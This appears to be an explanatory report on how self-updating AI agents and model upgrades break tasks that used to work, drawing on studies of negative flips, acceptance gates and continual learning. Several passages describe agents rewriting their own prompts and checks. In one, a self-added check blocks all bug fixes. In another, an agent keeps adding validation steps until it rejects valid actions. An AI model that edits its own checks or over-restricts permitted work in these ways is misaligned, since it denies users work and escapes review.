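# When an AI agent's self-update breaks what used to work: measuring, testing and gating regressions

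## What it means for an agent's update to break working behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor and acting on what they return. An ordinary agent changes only when its developers release a new version, whereas a self-updating agent changes its own prompts, memory, skills, code or weights and keeps the changes for later tasks. Such a change can raise the agent's overall success rate and still make it fail at tasks it used to complete.

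Suppose an agent in daily use has proposed a new version of itself. The version in use is the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is the candidate. Someone runs both on the same 200 test tasks, with this result:

| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent solves | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Incumbent fails | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Suppose an update to an agent repairs 20 of 200 tasks and breaks 10. The agent now solves 150 tasks instead of 140, so its success rate rises from 70% to 75%. An update that repaired 10 tasks and broke none would produce the same increase, so the success rates alone can't distinguish the two updates.

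A negative flip is a case that the incumbent gets right and the candidate gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used these terms for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They took the word "regression" from the software industry, where it means a loss of performance after an update, not the statistical method. Churn is the share of cases that flip in either direction, here 30 of 200. The compatibility score is the share of the incumbent's successes that the candidate keeps, here 130 of 140.

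Fixes and breakages can almost cancel out in an agent's overall score. In *TimeEvo*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an agent make one pass through its answers to time-series questions and revise them. Of the 147 answers it changed, 49 went from wrong to right, 56 from right to wrong, and 42 from one wrong answer to another. Its overall score changed by less than a point. The agent revised only its answers, not its own prompts or code, but fixes and breakages can cancel out in the same way after a lasting update.

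The ten broken tasks matter most to people who relied on the agent for them. A user's mental model is their learned picture of where the system is right and where it errs. Their trust is calibrated when how much they rely on the system matches how often it is right on that kind of case. A user who had stopped checking the agent's work on those ten tasks, because it was always correct, now has an outdated mental model and trusts the agent too much on them.

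### What a self-updating agent can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at time *t* as a pair, (θ*ₜ*, Σ*ₜ*). θ*ₜ* is the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Σ*ₜ* is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: prompts, memory, tools and control code. Ren and colleagues call this the scaffold, and many other researchers call it the harness. A self-update replaces some part of θ*ₜ* or Σ*ₜ* with a version that persists. The plans and notes an agent builds up while working on a task do not count as an update, because the agent normally discards them when the task ends.

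The smallest lasting change to an agent is a note in its memory. The agent in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) writes notes after every task, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice. For example, the advice under the title "User-Specific Information Navigation" was at first to look for the right links on a website. Later, it was also to check the options found against the task's requirements. For each new task, the agent finds similar past tasks and adds their notes to its instructions.

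An edit to a shared prompt applies to every task, including tasks unlike the one that led to the edit. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA, a method that rewrites a section of strategy advice in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task. They first gave the agent requests that left out details its tools needed, and GEPA added a rule to ask the user for whatever was missing. They then gave it requests that supplied every detail, and penalised it for needless questions. GEPA rewrote the advice so that the agent called its tools directly.

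A skill file holds a reusable recipe for one kind of job, along with a description, the conditions for using it and the other components it needs. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian et al., 2026) describes an edit to a skill that finds and ranks passages of text. The old recipe removed duplicate passages before ranking. The edit made a useful change, swapping in a different ranking model, but silently dropped the step that removed duplicates. Answers stay the same when a search returns no duplicates, but when it returns many, copies of one passage crowd the top of the ranking. In the paper's main runs, 71% of proposals edited an existing skill, 18% added one, 7% merged skills and 4% deleted one.

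*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets a coding agent rewrite its control code, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools. The agent began with a tool that could only display or replace whole files, and rebuilt it to display selected lines and replace selected strings.

Changes to the weights are slower and take more computation than prompt edits. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage and write out several of its implications. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on that text so that it could answer questions about the passage without the passage in its input. An operator can often undo a prompt edit by restoring the old file and reading the difference between the versions, but a change in weights can't be read this way.

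### The update loop

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle for updating a harness. The agent works on tasks, and the system collects its failures. The agent uses those failures and its earlier history to write one or more edits, each of which produces a candidate. Each candidate then attempts a sample of test tasks, called the validation set. A rule called the acceptance gate uses the results either to select one candidate to replace the incumbent or to reject them all and keep the incumbent. An accepted candidate takes over the users' tasks and writes the next round of edits.

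A gate can detect losses only on the tasks it reruns. In the 200-task example, the agent would draft its edit from the 60 tasks that the incumbent fails. If the gate then reran only those 60, it would record 20 repairs and no losses, because all ten broken tasks are among the other 140. Yi and colleagues report that systems for improving skills typically admit a candidate after rerunning only the task that prompted the edit.

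A broader test can miss losses for the same reason. Chen and colleagues also studied Meta-Harness, a method whose gate accepts an edit only if accuracy improves on validation tasks of the kind the agent is learning at the time. The agent had earlier written a rule against calling tools when a request lacked details, and copied it into its prompt, memory and skill files. While the agent was learning from requests that supplied every detail, the gate accepted an edit that replaced the rule in all three places with an instruction to run the tools at once. Losing the rule did not lower the agent's score, because it had no reason to ask for details in the validation tasks at that stage.

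Some loops keep an archive of versions instead of always putting the newest accepted one into service. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, the agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes the code for it. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and takes a 200-task test only if it ranks among the best so far. The system archives every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent or fails tasks its parent solved, and picks the parents of later versions from this archive. This tolerance is useful for a search. The best agent solved 50% of its benchmark tasks, up from 20% at the start, but its line of descent included two dips in performance that users who depend on a single current version would have experienced.

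### How a self-update differs from a developer's release

Human developers also break working behaviour when they make changes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without good evaluations fall into a cycle in which fixing one failure creates others. Self-updates make this harder, first because they are so frequent. In 2020 Yan and colleagues observed that operators updated trained models only sporadically, because any regression risked breaking the software that processed the models' output. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' coding agent produced 80 new versions in about two weeks, and Ouyang and colleagues' agent adds to its memory after every task.

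Few people could read every change at that pace, and some systems don't require it. In Ouyang and colleagues' design, new notes go straight into the store without being tested for their effect on other tasks. A language model first judges whether the agent's attempt succeeded, without a correct answer to compare it with, and the agent draws its lesson from that judgement. On a set of online shopping tasks, the judge was right 72.7% of the time. When the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's average success rate hardly changed, but the average doesn't show which tasks the agent got worse at. By contrast, Cai and colleagues' MOSS system requires the user's approval before an update goes live and can restore the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

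Self-updates also tend to start from failures. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) studies an extreme case. The experimenters gave each agent only tasks that its language model had failed in three earlier attempts, and excluded any occasional success from the material for updates. The agents learned to repair failures, but they did not improve on unseen tasks. An edit drafted from failures can also break working behaviour. The record of 60 failures contains little about what the 140 successes depend on, so the agent can remove a rule or a step that those successes need without any sign that it mattered.

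Finally, the faults in each accepted version carry forward, because that version handles users' next tasks and writes the next edits. Damage to its ability to edit therefore makes later repairs harder. When Zhang and colleagues ran their system without the archive, keeping only the latest working agent, a poor self-edit made further improvement more difficult. An update can also break every task at once. In one run in *SEAGym* (2026), an environment for evaluating self-updating agents, success on earlier batches had reached 57.5%, but then all 40 tasks in the final batch ended in a configuration error, including 16 that had previously passed. An operator would notice that collapse within minutes, but could miss ten scattered negative flips for weeks if the average was rising.

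### Why ordinary regression testing does not carry over unchanged

Software engineers have long dealt with updates that break working features. NASA defines regression testing as systematically re-testing software after a change to check that the change has not introduced defects or broken existing functions. Programmers keep a regression suite, a set of tests for behaviour that must survive every update, and run it whenever they fix a bug or add a feature. The simplest tests give the program a fixed input and compare its output with a known correct answer. But the entry *Regression testing* in *The Encyclopedia of Software Engineering* notes that teams sometimes skip the tests because frequent runs take too much time and computing.

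Much of this applies to agents. Anthropic's training material *continuous evals in ci* advises teams to run a test suite on any change to an agent's instruction files or skills, on the grounds that these files shape an agent's behaviour as code shapes a program's. However, the tests need rethinking.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, whereas a conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input. If someone ran the incumbent twice on the 200 tasks, some results would probably differ even though nothing had changed. A single failure on a task that used to pass is therefore weak evidence of a regression.

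Unlike a sorting routine, a request to summarise a report or fix a bug can also have many acceptable answers, so a test that compares the new answer with a saved one word for word will reject harmless rephrasing. Testing only the final answer can also miss a real fault. In the passage-ranking skill, the old and new versions give the same final answer whenever a search returns no duplicates, so such a test would pass an edit that had removed a necessary step. Yi and colleagues therefore test some of the agent's steps as well as its answers, while allowing that different sequences of steps can be equally valid.

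The hardest problem is that nobody has a full specification for an agent that accepts open-ended requests. Under the ISO/IEC 90003 definition, which Squoring's *Regression Testing* reproduces, testers verify that a changed system "still complies with its specified requirements". But an agent's developers may never have written down that it should remove duplicates before ranking, or ask for a missing date before booking a flight. The tester therefore has to use the incumbent's past successes as the standard. Some of that behaviour may be accidental or no longer wanted, so a good update will sometimes have to change it.

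A suite built from past successes also contains only a sample of them. Its coverage is the share of behaviour worth keeping that the suite checks. Suppose the suite for the example agent contained 100 of the 140 tasks that the incumbent solves. If all ten broken tasks were among the other 40, the candidate would pass every test.

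## How often a better model breaks cases its predecessor got right

Most of the evidence about broken cases comes from studies that replace one trained model with another, not from agents that edit themselves. Researchers run both models on the same test cases and count the negative flips. Some report the count as a share of all cases, and others as a share of the cases the old model got right. In the 200-task example, the ten broken tasks are 5% of all tasks but about 7% of the tasks the incumbent got right.

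### Image classifiers and early language models

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a classifier must sort into 1,000 categories. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the test images, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. Because the two are equally accurate, replacing either with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many.

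Switching to a better model reduced regressions only a little. When the smaller ResNet-18 was trained a second time, 6.44% of all images went from right to wrong. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but 4.89% of images still went from right to wrong. The larger model fixed ResNet-18's mistakes on about 9.3% of images, but new mistakes cancelled roughly half of that gain. Starting the new model from the old model's weights did not prevent regressions either, which matters for agents that update by further training.

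Language tasks showed the same pattern. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, an early language model that researchers adapted to many classification tasks. One task was to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. Moving from the base version of BERT to the large one raised accuracy by 0.35 points but broke 2.82% of the cases, about eight times the gain. Retraining the base version with a different random seed broke 2.32%.

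To see where the losses fell, Xie and colleagues also generated 500 sentence pairs for each of several language skills, such as recognising synonyms or matching an active sentence with its passive form. On one of the active-passive tests, the old model made almost no errors, but the new one failed 90% of the pairs. A model tended to pass or fail nearly all the pairs of a given kind. The pairs came from templates and closely resemble one another, so failures on natural requests would probably be less concentrated. Still, an overall loss of 2 or 3% can break nearly everything one user relied on, even if most users are unaffected.

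*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) tested models that turn requests to a voice assistant into structured commands. A larger model got 1.3 percentage points more of the requests right than a smaller one. But on 3.32% of all requests, the larger model was wrong where the smaller one had been right, and these new mistakes made up a quarter of its errors.

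### Newer language models

Updates still break cases in recent language models, which are far more capable than BERT. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next word or word fragment, so rerunning it would give the same answer.

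The losses varied widely between tasks. On primary-school maths problems, Qwen3 got only 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it got 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) wrong. Its overall accuracy still rose by 2.1 points, so it must have correctly answered about 430 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed. The models had to pick an option without writing out any reasoning, and both were right less than half the time, so some of the 365 lost answers were probably lucky guesses that Qwen3 did not repeat.

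Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) included commercial models in their tests for *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. Each model read a search query and a passage, then graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if it matched a human's grade exactly. The researchers changed only the model, not the prompt.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but 5.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but their results are consistent only if it is a share of all judgements. They report a loss of 28.0% for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, which lowered accuracy by 20 to 22 points. GPT-4o Mini was right at most 60.3% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgements could have lowered accuracy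 by no more than 17 points. On that reading, the Gemini upgrade lost about 11% of the judgements the older model got right.

The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of judgements, whereas switching back broke 21.8%. Yu and colleagues therefore warn against returning to an older model to save money. Undoing an update breaks everything the update repaired, so the two rates differ by exactly the gain in accuracy, here 15.1 points. In the 200-task example, restoring the incumbent would recover 10 tasks and break 20.

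The prompt also affected how much an update broke. Yu and colleagues tried a single prompt that asked for a grade and a longer procedure in which the model scored the passage against a list of questions. The move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash broke 4.8% of judgements with the single prompt and 11.5% with the question list. The GPT Mini update broke more with the single prompt (28.0%) than with the question list (11.5%). A loss measured with one harness may therefore be a poor guide to the loss with another.

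Yu and colleagues then had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the two versions' written reasoning in nearly 12,000 broken Gemini judgements. With the single prompt, the most common fault, found in 31.3% of cases, was giving too much weight to one detail. With the question list, 18.3% of the failures had sound reasoning followed by a score that contradicted it. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 50 classifications by hand.

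Repeated runs of the Gemini models gave almost the same overall accuracy, but individual judgements may still have changed between runs, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Both studies count flips from single answers, but separating lasting losses from chance ones requires repeated sampling.

### The gap at the frontier

The published evidence seems to include no large case-by-case comparisons of successive flagship models from 2026. Yu and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT models, including recent releases, but only from the lighter, cheaper product lines and only on grading relevance. Sheng and Lu left out closed commercial models because their method needed access to the models' internal workings.

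Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tested Anthropic's larger models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, but with only 25 prompts, which they entered by hand and ran three to five times each. Code for database queries and logins stayed stable across versions, while output for tasks that required a strict format changed more. Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its results in descriptive data that the prompt had not requested. The researchers also saw Sonnet 4 pass every test on a database function one day and fail one of them the next, and suggested that Anthropic had made an unannounced change. Chance could explain the failure equally well, since identical prompts also passed in some of their runs and failed in others.

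Some developers probably have the necessary data but don't report it in this form. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a coding model before and after further training, pairing the two versions' runs task by task. But its close reading concentrates on tasks that the old version failed and the new one passed, which helps explain the improvement and leaves out the tasks that broke.

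### Replacing a search component

An agent can also start failing cases it used to get right when a tool changes but its language model stays the same. Many agents use a retriever, a search component that selects the passages the language model reads before it answers. Irankhah and Arif (*RAGFlip*, 2026) replaced BM25, an old and widely used keyword search, with three neural retrievers, which match queries with passages using trained language models. They counted a query as a success if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results.

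All three replacements were much better overall. On Natural Questions, a set of 3,452 queries, replacing keyword search with the E5 retriever raised the number of successes from 1,600 to 2,959 when each system could return ten passages. E5 fixed 1,422 queries and broke 63, or 3.9% of the keyword search's successes. When each system could return only one passage, E5 broke 28.6% of the keyword search's successes, and the BGE retriever broke 37.5%.

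When Irankhah and Arif slightly adjusted the settings of the keyword search, the two variants broke 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes. The neural retrievers broke 63 to 97, so their losses were not simply the result of making a change.

The share of earlier successes that broke also depended on how success was defined. Questions in another collection, HotpotQA, need facts from more than one passage. When a search counted as successful if it returned one relevant passage among ten, the replacements broke about 2% of earlier successes, compared with 12 to 17% when it had to return every relevant passage. When a small language model answered HotpotQA questions from the retrieved passages, some of the broken searches led to wrong answers but others did no harm, so counting broken searches doesn't show how many tasks broke.

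The table below puts several of these updates on the same footing, with losses as a share of the old version's successes.

| Update | Task | Old success rate | New success rate | Old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 (Sheng and Lu) | Primary-school maths | about 91% | about 94% | 2.6% |
| BERT base to large (Xie and colleagues) | Matching questions | 90.8% | 91.1% | 3.1% |
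| Keyword search to E5 (Irankhah and Arif) | Finding a passage, ten results | 46% | 86% | 3.9% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 (Yan and colleagues) | Classifying photographs | 69.8% | 74.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite (Yu and colleagues) | Grading relevance | 47–59% | 54–62% | about 11% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (Yu and colleagues) | Grading relevance | 23–24% | 36–41% | about 29% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 (Sheng and Lu) | Hard multiple choice | 41.5% | 43.6% | 29.3% |

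The size of an improvement is a poor guide to how many of its predecessor's successes a new model will lose. Llama 3.1 gained about 15 points and lost 29% of its predecessor's successes, while BERT gained a third of a point and lost 3%. The new model's success rate is a better guide, because a model that rarely fails can fail on only a few of the cases its predecessor got right. Losses should therefore shrink on tasks that the newest models have nearly mastered, but could be much larger on tasks they still often fail.

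### Why retraining breaks old successes

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error. For a classifier with weights *w* and *N* training examples, the usual aim is to find the *w* that minimises

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p_w*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*),

where *p_w*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label *yᵢ* for input *xᵢ*. The old model appears nowhere in this formula. Two new models with the same average error are equally good by this measure, even if one keeps every old success and the other loses many.

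In the 200-task example, the incumbent solves 140 tasks and the candidate fails 50, for a success rate of 75%. At that same success rate, the update could break anywhere from 0 to 50 tasks. It would break none if all 50 failures were among the 60 tasks the incumbent already fails, and 50 if they were all among the other 140. If the failures were scattered at random, it would break 140 × 50/200 = 35 tasks on average.

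Real updates break fewer cases than they would if the new model's errors fell at random, because both versions are usually trained on much the same data and many of the same cases are hard for both. Yan and colleagues found that the retrained ResNet-18 broke 6.44% of the images, compared with about 21% if its errors had fallen at random. But nothing in ordinary training pushes that figure to zero. They explain that two runs of the same procedure can end with very different weights but almost the same average error, and the errors then fall on different cases.

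Xie and colleagues suggest that each training run picks up only some of the patterns in the data that would solve the task. Two models that rely on different patterns can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual cases. As evidence, they report that combining the votes of several models trained from different seeds reduced the average share of broken cases on one task from 4.3% to 3.1%, as one would expect if voting cancels out the peculiarities of each run.

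Learning new abilities can also damage old ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that learn additional categories. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, and its margin is the correct category's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one. Adding categories shrinks the margins of the old ones, so a small shift in the scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one ImageNet update of this kind, 9.15% of the test images from the old categories went from being classified correctly to incorrectly.

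The losses would matter less if they fell only on cases where the old model had been unsure. Sheng and Lu tested this by measuring how often a randomly chosen broken case had a lower confidence score under the old model than a randomly chosen kept one. A result of 50% would mean that confidence didn't help predict which cases would break. On MMLU-Pro the result was between 74% and 84%, so the broken cases tended to be ones the old model was less confident in. On a set of programming problems it was between 44% and 64%, little better than chance, although each comparison there used only 10 to 17 broken cases. At least for code, then, an operator can't assume that an update will preserve the correct answers the old model was confident in.

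Some later training methods, such as MUSCLE, add agreement with the old model to the objective. Like ordinary training, an acceptance gate that compares only average success rates gives a candidate no extra credit for keeping what already worked.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known claim that a model had become worse concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June 2023 versions. In the first version of the study, they gave each model 500 prime numbers and asked whether each number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

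Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the test measured a change of habit. They ran the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A test made only of primes would make this change look like a collapse in skill, although in their view neither version was really checking for divisors. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt.

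Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced set, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which called 98.7% of the numbers composite. The March version can't have been answering "prime" every time, because that would have scored only 50%. But the new composites were a random sample, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with such small factors. The revised result shows that the March version could spot easy composites, but not whether it could test hard ones.

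Other results in the revised study also suggest a change in habit. The prompt told the model to think step by step, and the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, enough for a yes or no. When the researchers removed the instruction, the March version's accuracy dropped to 59.6%, while the June version's stayed at 51.0%. Most of the decline came from the June version no longer writing out its steps. GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions.

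A change that stops a saved prompt from working has the same immediate effect on the user whether the model has lost an ability or changed its behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their tasks, and that a change in behaviour can undo it. In the same study's code-writing test, for example, the June model tended to add text around its code, and the first version of the study counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct. A person could copy out the code and ignore the rest, but software that ran the whole answer as a program would crash.

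The difference matters when choosing a repair, because a new instruction may restore an old habit, while a lost ability may require keeping the old model for the affected tasks. The test has to use the prompts people rely on, since a new prompt written to bring out the model's best performance could hide the break. An agent's harness consists largely of such prompts, so replacing the model can break tasks even if nobody edits the harness.

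## What agents break when they edit themselves, and why

When an agent edits its harness, the language model stays the same, so if the agent then fails a task it used to complete, researchers can often trace the failure to a particular line of a prompt or program. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen and colleagues gave agents one kind of task after another and measured how learning each kind affected the others. The agents usually improved on average, but they lost part of what they had learned earlier.

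### Learning one kind of task after another

The tasks came from three collections. BIRD asks an agent to answer questions by querying a database, BFCL asks it to carry out requests by calling software tools, and ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science experiments. Chen and colleagues arranged them into four streams, with 50 learning tasks of each kind in a row:

- Topic: three databases in turn, on Formula 1 racing, a programming community and thrombosis.
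- Procedure: tool requests with missing details, then complete requests, as described earlier.
- Domain: science experiments, then complete tool requests, then the racing database.
- Combined: two databases, then incomplete requests, then complete ones.

The agent ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, kept one harness throughout and wasn't told when the type of task would change. It learned through ReasoningBank's notes, GEPA's prompt rewrites or Meta-Harness's edits, which can include changes to the control code.

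After every 50 tasks the researchers froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, with eight attempts at each. Let *A*(*t*, *k*) be the accuracy on tasks of kind *k* after *t* learning tasks, and *B_k* the accuracy with the original harness. The agent starts learning kind *k* at position *s_k* and finishes at *e_k*, and the stream ends at *T*. Three measures follow:

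- Plasticity is *A*(*e_k*, *k*) − *B_k*, the gain on a kind of task by the time the agent finishes learning it.
- Interference is the average of max(0, *B_k* − *A*(*t*, *k*)) over the tests up to *s_k*, the damage to a kind of task that the agent has not yet started to learn.
- Forgetting is max(0, *A*(*e_k*, *k*) − *A*(*T*, *k*)), the loss between finishing that kind and the end of the stream.

All three methods finished ahead of the original harness on average. The figures below are percentage points, averaged over the four streams.

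| Method | Gain at end of stream | Plasticity | Interference plus forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +2.5 | +3.3 | 1.9 |
| GEPA | +3.7 | +6.2 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | +1.4 | +2.2 | 2.1 |

GEPA had both the largest gains and the largest losses. In the procedure stream, it raised accuracy on incomplete requests by 15.5 points, from about 54% to 69%, then lost 13.0 of those points while learning to handle complete requests. It still finished the stream 4.5 points ahead overall, with net gains of 6.5 points on complete requests and 2.5 on incomplete ones. Comparing only the final agent with the original would therefore show improvement on both request types and miss the 13-point drop experienced by a user who had come to rely on the agent after its first 50 tasks.

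These measures can miss some losses and exaggerate others. They average accuracy over each kind of task, so a positive flip on one database question cancels out a negative flip on another. They also count every fall in accuracy but treat a rise as zero, so chance variation alone would produce some apparent forgetting. Most of the accuracy figures come from 400 attempts at 50 tasks, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret, but a fall of 13 points is much too large to dismiss as chance.

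### A rule for one kind of task applied to all

By the time the agent had worked through both databases in the combined stream, GEPA and Meta-Harness had each added instructions to explore the data first and test commands before submitting an answer. These instructions make sense for databases, but the agent also followed them on incomplete tool requests, where it called lookup tools instead of asking the user for the missing detail. Before the agent had learned from any of these requests, its accuracy on them fell 6.8 points below the original harness with GEPA and 4.8 points below it with Meta-Harness.

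A rule in code can do more damage, because the model can't ignore it. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) let a coding agent improve its harness on 50 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-Bench benchmark. The agent then learned to write tests that expose reported bugs, using tasks from SWT-Bench, and its harness acquired a check that rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. That check suits test-writing but blocks bug fixes, which require changes to the source code. When the researchers added it to the best bug-fixing harness, the success rate fell from 96% to 0%, even though the model could presumably still write the fixes.

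Other edits lowered the score less. While learning to add features to software, the agent adopted a longer routine and began blocking commands that reach the network. These changes cut bug-fixing success from 96% to 66% and more than tripled the time per task. A set of reminders about time limits left success at 96% but made each task take 79% longer, a slowdown that a gate based on success alone would not detect.

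Zhao and colleagues read the code changes and logs by hand to find out why tasks went from passing to failing. They attributed 87.1% of the cases to unsuitable checks and reminders, 8.2% to unsuitable routines and 0.6% to time limits.

They also found that closely related tasks interfered less with each other. After five rounds of learning to write tests, the agent had lost at least 98% of its bug-fixing success under both update methods. After learning to add features, which also involves changing source code, it had lost 29% of that success under one method and 66% under the other (from 94% to 32%). The starting scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best version on the same tasks the agent had learned from, but that could explain only a small part of such large drops.

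Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They saw the worst forgetting between two sets of nearly identical tool requests, and often saw none between science experiments and database questions. The two results are compatible if the risk comes from tasks that look alike but require opposite behaviour. Bug-fixing and test-writing both start from a bug report and source code, but an agent has to change that code to fix a bug and must leave it unchanged when writing tests.

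Conditional rules would avoid many of these conflicts, but the agent has to find the right condition. In an earlier version of the experiment, Meta-Harness wrote a check that required source code for some tasks and tests for others. The check identified the test-writing tasks by a sentence pattern they all shared. After the researchers varied the wording, they no longer saw Meta-Harness write such conditions.

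### Later edits that overwrite earlier ones

A prompt has limited room, and each rewrite can squeeze out older advice. In Chen and colleagues' topic stream, GEPA's advice about the racing database made up the whole strategy section after the first 50 tasks, 75% of it after the second database and 40% after the third. Accuracy on racing questions fell from 7.5 points above the original harness to 3.5 points above, and then to 2.0 points below.

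The combined stream had a more abrupt case. When the agent moved from databases to tool requests, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one (1,034 characters). By the end of the stream, a four-point gain on racing questions had disappeared.

An edit can also reverse an earlier rule. GEPA's rewrite for complete requests told the agent to call its tools directly. The rewrite made the agent ask for missing details less often when requests were incomplete, in 11.2% of attempts instead of 29.8%. This change accompanied the 13-point drop described above.

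Shuffling the different kinds of task into one stream, so that the agent would keep seeing evidence for every rule, did not solve the problem. GEPA's final gain shrank from 5.8 points to 0.9, and scores on both databases ended below where they had started. GEPA still had to fit advice for four kinds of task into one prompt.

The same thing can happen in a store of skills. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, studied an agent that kept a fixed number of mathematical skills and deleted the least used whenever the store was full. As its work moved from geometry to number theory, the agent deleted useful geometry skills to make room for new ones.

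The researchers also had an agent build a customer-service workflow on simple tasks, then revise it using its failures on complex ones. The agent kept adding validation steps until the workflow rejected valid but slightly unusual actions and gave up on tasks it could have completed. In a second version, the researchers reminded the agent of the original workflow's aims and output rules during each revision. That agent solved 52.8% of the simple tasks, compared with 41.8% without the reminders, and also did better on the complex ones. The percentages suggest there were fewer than 70 simple tasks, so the difference may be about eight tasks. Still, the result suggests that an agent can protect old behaviour without limiting what it learns from new tasks.

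### A memory that resembles the task but needs a different procedure

ReasoningBank adds notes without rewriting old ones. To choose a note, it converts each request into a list of numbers and finds the stored request with the most similar list. This works well when tasks differ in subject. Once the store held notes on both science experiments and databases, the agent never retrieved a note on one subject for a task on the other, and it forgot nothing in the domain stream.

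No similarity threshold can separate incomplete tool requests from complete ones, because both use the same tools and nearly the same language. An incomplete request had an average similarity of 0.837 to its closest match among other incomplete requests and 0.840 to its closest match among complete ones. By the end of the procedure stream, 52% of incomplete requests retrieved a note from a complete one, which encouraged the agent to act when it should have asked. The agent's gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

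An operator reviewing the notes one at a time could easily miss this fault, because each note was good advice for the task it came from and the earlier notes that would have helped were still in the store.

The method also had trouble with new kinds of task, because it always retrieved the closest note, however distant. Before the agent had learned from any incomplete requests in the combined stream, the method gave it advice about databases for every one of them. Accuracy fell as much as 3.2 points below that of the original harness.

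### A code edit that stops everything

The configuration error that stopped all 40 tasks in one *SEAGym* run was a mismatched name. An edit had rewritten the component that monitors the agent's progress, which now expected a setting called "max_iterations", but the configuration file still called it "max_repetitions". The next update corrected the name.

A longer run had both sudden and gradual losses. The researchers retested saved versions of one agent on the 80 tasks it had learned from. The original solved 34, and later versions solved 38, 37 and 42. The next version solved only 6, and 66 tasks ended in errors, because new components were inserting reminders in a format the rest of the program could not read. Later edits fixed the format, and the final version solved 43.

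Compared with the original, that final version had 13 positive flips and 4 negative flips, so its compatibility score was 30 out of 34, or 88%. Anyone using the agent would have noticed the collapse to 6 tasks, but the four tasks still failing at the end are harder to spot because the total score had risen by nine. Each task was attempted only once at each stage, so some of those four failures could also be due to chance.

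The researchers investigated what made such collapses more likely. An agent that learned only from exam questions improved at first but ended with a version that failed every test task, while one that also learned from command-line tasks recovered from its collapse. They suggest that varied failures make a fault in shared code easier to recognise. But they report only one main run of each kind, and the mixed run would also have ended in near-total failure if it had stopped one round earlier.

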